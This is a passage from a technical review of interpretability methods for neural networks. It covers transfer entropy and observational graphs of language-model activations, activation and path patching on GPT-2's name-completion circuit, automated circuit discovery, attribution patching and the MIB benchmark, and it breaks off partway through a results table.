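*Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making* (Mahon and Venkatesh, 2023) applied the measure to a recurrent network, in which units feed signals back to one another. The network had learned a task in which the context determines how to respond to the evidence. The framework allows feedback loops because, like Time-Aware PC, it treats each unit at each time step as a separate node.

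Mahon and Venkatesh report that M-information flow tracks how the network accumulates evidence, shows that individual units specialise, and reveals how context selects the response. They also report that it predicts the "behavioral outcome" of interventions in the network. Their work extends the approach to networks with feedback, but the result covers only one task in an artificial network.

In a larger study, *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with a simpler measure. They removed channels from three image classifiers (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2) that sort photographs into 100 categories. A channel is the output of one learned filter applied across the image. For each channel, they estimated task information, which is how much the channel's average activation reveals about the margin between the correct category's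 score and the highest score among the wrong categories. Unlike M-information flow, this measure does not condition on the other channels.

They also measured replaceability, which is how well the other channels in the same layer can reconstruct the one removed. A channel may be highly informative about the task and still be easy to remove if other channels carry the same information, as with the two copies of M.

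Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining the network. When a removal did noticeable damage, they tried replacing the channel with a reconstruction from its eight most suitable neighbours. This helped in 84 percent of cases and typically repaired about two-thirds of the damage. The amount repaired correlated more strongly with the quality of the reconstruction (0.42) than with task information (0.23).

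Among channels with similar task information, the corresponding correlations were 0.22 and approximately zero. Task information can hardly predict differences among channels chosen for having similar amounts of it, so the near-zero correlation is not very surprising. It is also unsurprising that reconstruction quality predicts how well a reconstruction works.

The pruning tests are more direct. Safaai and colleagues removed channels in order of various scores and averaged the accuracy that remained over a range of pruning levels. The best score that used input strength or overlap with neighbours beat the best score that used task information in all three networks:

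| Network | Advantage over the best task-information score | Advantage over the best other baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8.0 points | 32.4 points |
| VGG-16 | 6.6 points | −9.7 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 10.1 points | 14.4 points |

In VGG-16, the winning baseline was the size of the weights. This makes the missing comparison in the earlier pruning study more important, because a measure that multiplies information by weight may owe much of its success to the weight.

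Measuring the overlap between channels also requires only observation, since an analyst can calculate it from recorded activations. Recordings can therefore help predict the effect of removing a component, but the analyst has to measure both how much information the component holds about the task and whether other components hold the same information. Safaai and colleagues looked for substitutes mainly within the same layer, so their measure can miss components in later layers that make up for the loss.

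## Transfer entropy between the components of a transformer

Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one series improves the prediction of another, so an analyst must decide what counts as time in a transformer before applying it. Time could run across layers, which compute one after another, or across token positions, since the model reads and writes text in order. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, note that transformers "permit multiple temporal interpretations", whereas a brain has a natural one. In either case, different prompts supply the repeated samples.

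### Layers as time

If layers are the time steps, the transfer entropy from X to Y is

T(X→Y) = I( Y in layer ℓ+1 ; X in layer ℓ | Y in layer ℓ )

The analyst runs many prompts, records the three activations on each, and estimates the conditional mutual information across prompts. Layer order fixes the direction of every edge.

The formula assumes that Y exists in both layers. A single coordinate of the residual stream does, but an attention head belongs to only one layer. GPT-2 small has a third head in each of its twelve layers, but these heads have separate weights, so conditioning on the third head of the previous layer does not condition on the target's past.

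Neuroscientists often have one long brain recording and treat each moment as another sample of the same process. This requires stationarity, which means the rule linking past to present stays the same. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so the rule changes from layer to layer. Suppose one layer sets Y to X plus noise, the next sets Y to −X plus noise, and both X and the noise have variance 1. Analysed separately, each layer has a Granger causality of ln 2, or 0.69. Pooling the two layers gives zero because the opposite effects cancel.

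Pooling can also create false edges. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at 64 successive points on 1,000 samples of text. They found that activations grew with depth, and they describe the dynamics as nonstationary. Two unrelated units that both grow with depth will covary in pooled data because depth is a confounder.

The remedy is to analyse each pair of layers separately, with only the prompts as samples. But Fernando and Guitchounts also found that a unit's values at successive points had a correlation above 0.8 even in early layers and a higher one in later layers. At a correlation of 0.9, a unit's previous value explains 81 percent of its variance, so any other component can explain at most another 19 percent.

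### Tokens as time

A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so the rule varies less across tokens than across layers. It still varies somewhat across tokens, because a head at the 500th token can attend to a hundred times as many positions as a head at the fifth.

The larger problem is that much of the information flow between components happens within one token. A head in layer 3 can feed an MLP in layer 4 at the same position, and the two are simultaneous if time is counted in tokens. A measure that uses only the previous token as the source will miss this influence unless it persists across tokens. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) addresses a similar problem among learned concepts in a single layer by modelling influences both within a token and from earlier tokens.

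Token time does offer a check for false edges. When a model processes a fixed text, nothing in layer 8 at one token can affect layer 3 at the next, because attention in layer 3 uses only the outputs of the embedding and earlier layers. Any transfer entropy from layer 8 to layer 3 must therefore come from the text or from estimation error. An analyst could count these impossible edges to estimate roughly how many of the possible ones are false. The check doesn't work when the model generates the text, because layer 8 then influences the next token, which layer 3 processes.

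### A dissertation and a proposed procedure

Clayton Barham's doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (2025), borrows from neuroscience in using transfer entropy to map information flows between the components of a transformer. Barham also responds to criticisms of transfer entropy to validate its use in transformers. The abstract does not mention the models, the estimator, specific findings, or a check by ablation.

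In the exclusive-or systems, transfer entropy could not divide a joint effect between two causes, and sometimes detected neither. These criticisms are relevant to transformers, whose attention heads routinely produce joint effects because they multiply values from one set of inputs by attention weights computed from others.

Mechanistic Validity, a project that organises existing methods for evaluating claims about circuits, proposes a more explicit procedure. As set out in Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, it uses layer order as time and has these steps:

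1. Run the model on prompts for one task and record the activations of its components.
2. For each earlier component X and later component Y, estimate I(Y;X | Z), where Z is every other component that could influence Y.
3. Repeat the estimate on many random resamples of the prompts, and keep the edges that appear in more than a chosen fraction of them.
4. Compare the graph with a circuit found by intervention, by counting the edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn one into the other.
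5. Test the most promising edges by activation patching.

The method's appeal is its efficiency, since one set of recordings covers every pair of components, but it remains a proposal. Mechanistic Validity explains how to interpret possible scores but gives no results for the procedure. It does report findings from other tools, such as *Criterion C2 — Structural Plausibility*, which compares weights in a GPT-2 circuit.

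It is also unclear what the program behind the procedure would compute, because the project describes the same script in four ways:

| Description | What the script calculates |
|---|---|
| A07 | Conditional mutual information, with resampling |
| Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* | How a perturbation of one component spreads to later ones |
| Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* | How well natural variation in one component predicts another |
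| Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* | Squared gradient times variance, or the share of variance that a regression explains |

Observing and intervening can give opposite answers. Perturbing a component is an intervention, and a gradient is the effect of a very small one. In the earlier example, neurons V and W have the same two inputs and no connection between them. The gradient of V with respect to W is zero, but a regression of V on W explains 44 percent of V's variance. Either number would count as the score under the last description in the table.

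### What to condition on

Even with a correct program, the analyst would find it hard to choose which variables to condition on. If the analyst conditions on the whole residual stream entering a layer, at every position the target can read, the stream fully determines the target's activation, as in the earlier case of three recorded layers. Every transfer entropy is then zero, however strong the connections are.

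The proposed procedure conditions on the other upstream components instead. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 132 heads and 11 MLPs upstream of it, so testing one of these means conditioning on the other 142. If the conditioning set also includes the embedded input, it determines X exactly, and the result is again zero. Without the input, the copying problem recurs because the remaining components still nearly determine X. Those before X carry much of the information the model used to compute it, and those after X receive its output.

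Conditioning on very little brings back the confounder. Let S be a property of the prompt, such as how formal it is, and suppose that X, Y and Y's predecessor in the previous layer each equal S plus an independent contribution from other features of the prompt. All four sources have variance 1, and X has no connection to Y. Given only its predecessor, Y has a variance of 1.5. Given X as well, the variance falls to 1.33, so the transfer entropy is

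½ log₂(1.5/1.33) = 0.085 bits

even though changing X would do nothing to Y. X simply provides a second reading of S.

Mechanistic Validity argues that transfer entropy can distinguish real transmission between two heads from both heads reading the same part of the residual stream, but it also concedes that common inputs can confound Granger causality. These claims are inconsistent because the two measures are equivalent for Gaussian variables like those in the example, so common inputs can confound transfer entropy too.

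An analyst might try a middle way, choosing the conditioning set step by step. Optimal causation entropy, an established method, adds likely causes of a target one at a time and then removes those that prove unnecessary. Its abbreviation, oCSE, happens to be the same as that of Mechanistic Validity's script. According to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023), the conditioning set stays fairly small when the network is sparse. A transformer's effective connections may be sparse even though its wiring is dense. The 1,051 channels that passed the test in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* average about eight per head in the layers after the first.

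The method still depends on each target having one correct set of causes. *CausationEntropy* (2026) explains that the direct causes form the minimal set of nodes that maximises causation entropy. As in the earlier examples, there are two minimal sets when two nodes are exact copies, and the search can miss a pair of nodes that affects the target only through their exclusive-or.

Mechanistic Validity's other observational proposals face the same difficulties. Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* includes a planned script for the PC algorithm, which nobody has yet written, and one for NOTEARS, which fits all the edges at once:

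minimise (1/2n) ‖A − AW‖² + λ‖W‖₁, with no cycles in W

Here A contains the activations on n prompts, W contains the strengths of the edges, and the λ term favours graphs with few edges. Layer order already rules out cycles, so if the analyst enforces that order, the method becomes a set of sparse regressions, each predicting one component from earlier ones. Mechanistic Validity acknowledges in *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery* that an edge found this way may be merely predictive.

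Adding independent noise to each component while the model runs would supply the missing variation. Conditioning would then work much as it does in noisy systems, but adding the noise would be an intervention.

### Forty prompts

The example command for Mechanistic Validity's procedure uses 40 prompts. A linear regression with an intercept and 39 predictors can usually fit 40 data points perfectly. With 142 conditioning variables, both regressions used for Granger causality would also fit perfectly, and the ratio of their error variances would be 0/0. This holds even if the analyst reduces each component's output to a single number, rather than using the full vector of 768 numbers that a component of GPT-2 small writes to the residual stream.

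Estimating information directly has the same problem. If each component's activation differs on every prompt, it identifies the prompt. If an analyst then treats each distinct activation as a separate value, every pair of components appears to share log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, and every conditional mutual information comes out as zero. Useful estimates require assumptions about how activations with similar values relate to each other.

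Conditioning on only one variable makes a linear test possible but not very sensitive. With 40 prompts, a partial correlation must be about 0.44 for a test at the 5 percent level to detect it 80 percent of the time. If none of GPT-2 small's 12,090 pairs of components were related, the test would still produce about 600 false positives.

Resampling can remove many of these chance results, though a standard bootstrap sample of 40 prompts contains only about 25 different ones. It can't remove confounding, which is present in every resample. If a shared input gives two components a correlation of 0.7, an ordinary correlation test on 40 fresh prompts will find the false edge more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the edge would look very stable.

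More prompts are usually easy to collect, and they would reduce the errors due to chance. They would also make confounded edges more convincing. In the example with S, about 70 prompts are enough to detect the false edge 80 percent of the time.

### Graphs built from language-model activations

Researchers built several observational graphs of language models in 2025 and 2026, most of them from correlations over tokens. Most of these studies also included interventions, but they rarely tested whether changing the component at one end of an edge changed the component at the other.

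*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) correlated the activations of units within a layer as GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models read passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict, from each graph of correlations, how well the language model had predicted the passage. In the three smaller models they compared in detail, the graphs explained 85 to 91 percent of the variation in prediction quality, while the activations explained about 40 percent. The graphs contain far more numbers than the activations, which may account for some of the difference.

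A graph can predict very well even if its edges don't show which units influence which. The units in one layer's residual stream receive their values at the same time, so none can affect another in the same layer at the same token. Zheng and colleagues intervened on the most connected 1 percent of units and measured accuracy on an exam-style benchmark. This tests whether those hubs affect the model's performance, but not whether the edges between them are causal.

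*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar design. Masking the neurons in ten functional networks, which make up less than 2 percent of GPT-2's neurons, hurt performance more than masking 15 percent at random. A network found by observation can therefore be a good place to look for important neurons, even if we don't know how those neurons influence one another.

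Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the length of each attention head's output vector over 100 generated tokens and measured the synergy and redundancy between every pair of heads. Synergy was highest in the middle layers. Ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the model's output more than ablating heads in random order, and adding noise to them hurt performance on mathematics problems more.

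Heads chosen at random come from every layer, so some of this difference may reflect depth rather than synergy. Comparing heads within the same layer would separate the two. Vector length is also a crude summary of a head's output. A head that writes "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another may produce vectors of equal length, in which case the recordings would not distinguish the two. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) calls the synergistic core "causally necessary" for tasks that require integration. The ablations support such a claim about groups of heads, but not about the links between pairs.

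In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their graph from features instead of heads or neurons. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as thousands of learned features with only a few active at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. After removing features that fire often in ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a module.

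Some modules corresponded to a country, and others to a type of fact such as a capital city. When the researchers suppressed the module for the country in the prompt and amplified the one for another country, the model answered about the second country 96 percent of the time. Using only the most influential feature for each country worked 83 percent of the time, so grouping features helped. The method worked less often on verbs, with a success rate of 48 percent for switching the verb and 23 percent for switching the requested transformation.

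These are strong interventions on whole modules, but they do not test the edges within each module. The prompts were short and the features were sparse. In a prompt of 35 tokens, two features that are each active on one token have a correlation of 1 if they share that token and −0.03 if they don't. An edge may therefore show only that both features respond to the word "China". Deng and colleagues also used ablation to help choose the modules, so their success rates do not measure how well correlation alone would have worked.

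Recordings of a feature can also mislead because its effect depends on whether it is active when the output is sensitive to it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) separates the average effect of ablating a feature into a part that depends on averages and a part that depends on this timing. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 elsewhere, and the output's sensitivity to the feature is 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. The average activation is 0.1 and the average sensitivity is 0.01, so their product is 0.001. The true average effect has a size of 0.1, a hundred times larger, because the feature is active exactly when the output depends on it.

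Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing edges in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*. In twelve language models, they trained detectors for twelve features associated with symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and risk-seeking. Each time step was a round of answers, rather than a layer or a token. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered 30 questions, and for each question it saw only its answers to the other 29 from the previous round. Influence could therefore pass only from one round to the next, under the same rule each time.

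The researchers amplified one feature during the first 25 rounds and measured the other eleven. Activation spread mainly to features of the same disorder, and much of it persisted after the amplification stopped. They also inferred a graph using J-PCMCI+, a time-series method related to the PC algorithm, and found dense links within each disorder and few between disorders.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
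|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The most connected 1 percent of units | Benchmark accuracy |
| *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* | Whole functional networks | Task performance |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Groups of heads | Output and accuracy |
| Deng and colleagues | Whole modules of features | The model's answers |
| Lee and colleagues | One feature at a time | The other features |

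Only the last of these designs measures one node's influence on another. It does not independently check an observational graph, because the data given to J-PCMCI+ included the amplified runs. Lee and colleagues could make that check by inferring the graph from undisturbed runs alone and using it to predict the effects of amplification. Even then, the edges would describe how the model responds to its own earlier answers, not which components pass information to one another while it computes a single answer.

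## Tracing a sentence-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

Few of the observational graphs of language models came with tests of their individual edges. Researchers who study circuits usually change an activation first and draw an edge only if something else changes. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" to complete a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to".

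A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. If Mary's logit exceeds John's by d, the model assigns Mary e^d times the probability of John. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the average difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

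### Replacing one activation

Activation patching requires a second prompt that lacks whatever makes the first one solvable. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence and put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing rules out either Alice or Bob. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference between Mary and John.
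2. Run it on the altered prompt and save the activation of every component.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its saved value from the altered run. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the first one.

If a is the original prompt, a′ the altered one, h the component and Y the logit difference, the result is

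Y(a) − Y(a | do(h = h(a′)))

Suppose the original run gives Mary a logit of 17.5 and John 14.0, a difference of 3.5. With one head patched, the logits are 16.7 and 14.2, a difference of 2.5. The head's effect is the drop of 1.0, which takes Mary from 33 times as probable as John to 12 times.

A researcher can also work in the opposite direction, inserting an activation from the original run into a run on the altered prompt:

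Y(a′ | do(h = h(a))) − Y(a′)

If the altered prompt gives a difference of 0 between Mary and John, and inserting the head's original activation raises it to 0.4, the effect in this direction is 0.4. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, describe the first quantity as a measure of necessity and the second as a measure of sufficiency. The two can disagree completely. Suppose components P and Q produce a logit difference of 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one:

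| How P and Q produce the answer | Effect of altering P in the original run | Effect of restoring P in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| They work only together | 3 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 3 |

Patching rules out confounders and can distinguish exact copies, but patching in only one direction can still miss a component, as the third row shows. The patched run also mixes activations from two prompts, so it may not resemble any state the model reaches on its own.

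### Following a single connection

Activation patching gives a component's total effect on the output. To find out whether one head influences another directly, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. To test the connection from a sender head to a receiver head, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output replaced by its value from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, so that no other head can relay the change.
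3. In this run, note the input that the receiver would have got from the residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt one last time, changing only the receiver's input to the noted value, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 isolates the direct effect, meaning the effect along paths that include no other attention head. The signal may still pass through the MLPs, because they are recomputed.

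A researcher can patch the receiver's queries, keys and values separately. Wang and colleagues began at the output, found the heads that affected it directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input. They averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### The circuit of 2022

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers label each head by layer and position, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

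| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about each token to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the news of the repetition to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John" |
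| Name movers | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Do the same with the sign reversed, lowering Mary's logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The model thus notices which name occurs twice, discounts it, and outputs the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to establish the connections, but relied partly on observation to work out what the heads do. The name movers put 59 percent of their attention on the correct name. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output favoured that name, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also used the heads' weights to calculate what a name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than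 20 percent for an average head.

A further set of interventions separated two kinds of information in the S-inhibition heads. One is the identity of the repeated name, and the other is where it first occurred. By patching in activations from sentences with one or both reversed, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference is roughly

2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

where each variable is 1 if the information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and identity is 0 if the name is an unrelated one. Position matters more than twice as much. An activation map by itself would not have revealed this, since both signals travel through the same four heads.

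To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average activation on the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87 percent of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit, with no backup or negative heads and only some of the others, came about as close to the full model, which makes this weaker evidence than it seems. A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still agree. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. However, a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

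The account did make a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discounting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when Mary is repeated as well. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name more likely 23 percent of the time when an extra sentence in the middle was about Mary, compared with 0.4 percent when it was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

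### Heads that make up for a loss

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated path patching on the model without those heads and found other heads performing the same function. They picked the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers.

Removing the name movers has a small total effect because later heads make up for most of the loss. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, and later heads add 2.8 more than before once the name movers are removed. Ablating the name movers then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. This correctly measures what the model loses, but it greatly understates what the name movers normally contribute. The lesion map of the microprocessor would have had the same fault if the chip had contained backup circuits.

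The negative heads also helped to compensate. They lowered Mary's logit less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. But two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have reacted, because they are in the same layer as the earliest name movers and their inputs had not changed. The name "backup" fits these two poorly, since their output is the same either way.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the model learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each step.

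Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the problem with a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw seems to have made no difference. Her throw's effect shows up if one imagines that she doesn't throw and that Billy's rock still never hits, as in the actual case.

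They apply the same remedy to GPT-2 by holding some downstream heads at their original values while patching a component. Since nobody knows in advance which heads will compensate, they average over many random choices of which heads to hold.

| | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patching | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Patching with downstream heads held fixed | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Ordinary patching would have led a researcher to rank the backup heads first. Path patching to the output avoids this by freezing all the other heads, which is why Wang and colleagues found the name movers before the backups.

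### Testing every edge

Wang and colleagues chose each experiment by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the complete graph and a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input. For each edge into the current component, replace the signal along that edge with its value from the altered prompt.
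3. Compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q). Here p is a token's probability in the intact model and q its probability in the reduced one. The result is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical.
4. If the edge's removal raises the divergence by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

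Each test takes a separate run over the whole set of prompts. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small when they treat queries, keys and values separately. On a coarser graph that did not separate them, a search with 50 prompts took eight minutes on one A100 processor. Some finer searches took several hours.

On the Mary and John task, ACDC returned nine heads, all of which were in the circuit Wang and colleagues found in 2022. It missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges and included them, but it also included several heads that were not in the 2022 circuit.

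ACDC's results depended heavily on how the researchers scored the predictions. They measured how well it separated the edges in the hand-made circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.87 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. When the goal is to keep the logit difference high, there is no reason to keep a head that lowers it. Both scores also use the hand-made circuit as the correct answer, although Conmy and colleagues warn that it probably contains unnecessary edges and omits important ones.

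Backups cause another problem. Suppose that either P or Q is enough to produce the answer, and that ACDC tests P first. Removing P's edge doesn't change the answer, so ACDC deletes the edge. Removing Q's edge then makes the answer disappear, so ACDC keeps that edge. If ACDC had tested Q first, it would have kept P's edge instead. The PC algorithm made the same arbitrary choice between exact copies, so intervening on one edge at a time does not prevent this problem. However, a researcher can discover ACDC's mistake by restoring P's edge and removing Q's.

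### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching replaces the thousands of separate runs with a single calculation. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation gives the effect of a very small change in each of the activation's numbers. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the two runs gives an estimate of the change that patching would cause:

estimated change in Y = (h(a′) − h(a)) · ∂Y/∂h

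If an activation is a single number that is 2 lower in the altered run, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change is −1. One backward pass, the operation used in training, computes the gradient for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the idea to edges, scoring all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

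The estimate assumes that the output responds along a straight line. Attention often doesn't. Suppose a name mover divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and the weight on "Mary" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for some score s. In the original run s is 6, and in the altered run it is −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but near s = 6 the curve is almost flat:

| Method | Estimated change in the weight on "Mary" |
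|---|---|
| Actually replacing s | −0.995 |
| Gradient at the original value | −0.030 |
| Gradient plus a correction for curvature | −0.206 |
| The same correction in five equal steps | −0.991 |

The plain gradient misses 97 percent of the effect. In a similar calculation, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that the score must change by about ln(1/α) to make a small weight α large. For the weight of 0.002 on "John" in the original run, that change is about 6.

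Attribution patching fails altogether if the researcher measures the output by its divergence from the original predictions. That divergence is zero, its minimum, in the unaltered run, so every gradient is also zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used measures such as the logit difference.

In a small model that completes Python documentation, attribution patching's estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the real effects of patching edges, and were about twice as large on average. Ranking edges by these estimates still recovered circuits identified by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, because choosing a circuit requires only a rough ranking, and important edges tended to have scores further from zero. Using attribution patching to discard most edges and ACDC to test the rest worked better than attribution patching alone.

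Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the output curves, then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

A high ratio of the first term to the size of the estimate is a warning sign. A ratio near 1 already means the error may be as large as the estimate, and in the attention example the ratio is 6. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the network downstream of the patched component. Correcting only for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. Their method calculates the full term for the components that look unreliable, in several steps if necessary. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, it cut the error by up to 82 percent.

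However, better estimates of single effects cannot reveal backups. Patching a name mover by itself has a small effect, so even a perfect approximation would show a small effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes more generally that accurate estimates for separate components do not guarantee a circuit that works when researchers patch its parts together.

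### Splitting an activation into its contributions

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, took a route that needs neither replaced activations nor statistics over many prompts. The residual stream is a sum, so anyone who knows the weights can calculate exactly what each component added to it on a given prompt. A head's output is also a sum over the tokens it attends to:

output of the head = Σ α_j f(x_j)

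Here x_j is the residual stream at token j, f is a fixed linear function given by the head's weights, and α_j is the attention on that token. (Ferrando and Voita treat the rescaling in layer normalisation as a constant, so that f stays linear.)

They then score each contribution z by how close it is to the total y:

proximity = ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, or 0 if this is negative

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the sum of all the proximities gives each contribution's importance. Suppose three components add (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) to the stream, for a total of (3, 1):

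| Contribution | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 60% |
| (1, 1) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 40% |
| (−1, 0) | 4 − 5, so 0 | 0 |

The algorithm starts at the last layer above the final token, keeps the contributions whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process for each place they came from.

This calculation avoids several problems with purely statistical maps. It follows only operations that the network performs, so two heads that read the same input don't get an edge merely because their activations covary. Exact copies each get credit for what they added. Backups don't distort the result either, because the calculation removes nothing for them to replace.

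But the size of a contribution doesn't measure its effect. In the table, the third component has an importance of zero, yet removing it would change the total from (3, 1) to (4, 1). The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that a name mover carried information from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads influence those weights by changing the name movers' queries, so the map cannot show this link as a route. The S-inhibition heads can appear in the map only because they also write to the residual stream at the end of the sentence.

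On the Mary and John task, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but they also included several that patching had not identified. These additional heads were also active on the three-name sentences, and they disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted one map from the other. The previous-token heads were important for both kinds of sentence. Patching detects what differs between two prompts, so it tends to miss general-purpose components that work the same way in both.

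Finding the routes for 50 examples took five seconds, about a hundredth of the eight minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC. Attribution patching avoids most of that extra time, since it also needs only a few passes.

### The choice of contrast prompt

Ferrando and Voita's main objection to patching is that its results depend on the altered prompt, which a person has to choose. In their example, GPT-2 small continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The researchers who first traced the circuit for this task used sentences with a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important for the original sentences were just as important for the 01 sentences, perhaps because the model still has to avoid 00. The same heads were less important when the starting year ended in 00.

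They measured this with their own method instead of repeating the patching, so the result is indirect evidence that the patched circuit would change. The logical difference between the two contrasts is also slight, since 99 of the 100 possible endings are at least 01. The model may simply treat round years differently.

The general point is sound, and researchers who use patching accept it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB* that the altered input largely defines the task. If it replaces one name with a random one, for example, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. Measuring any causal effect requires comparing two values of the cause, but a researcher can report the contrast and try others. The work of constructing suitable input pairs is harder to avoid, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) blames it for keeping circuit research largely confined to a few standard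 tasks.

### How the methods compare now

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, known as MIB, tests circuit-finding methods on four tasks and four models. It scores a circuit C by its faithfulness,

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model. MIB calculates f for circuits containing from 0.1 percent to 100 percent of the edges, then measures the average distance between f and 1. Zero is the best score. Circuits that recover nothing even with half of the edges score about 0.75.

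MIB also includes a small network trained to contain a known circuit. For that network, the score is the chance that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so 1 is best. The other columns give the average distance on the Mary and John task.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
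| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
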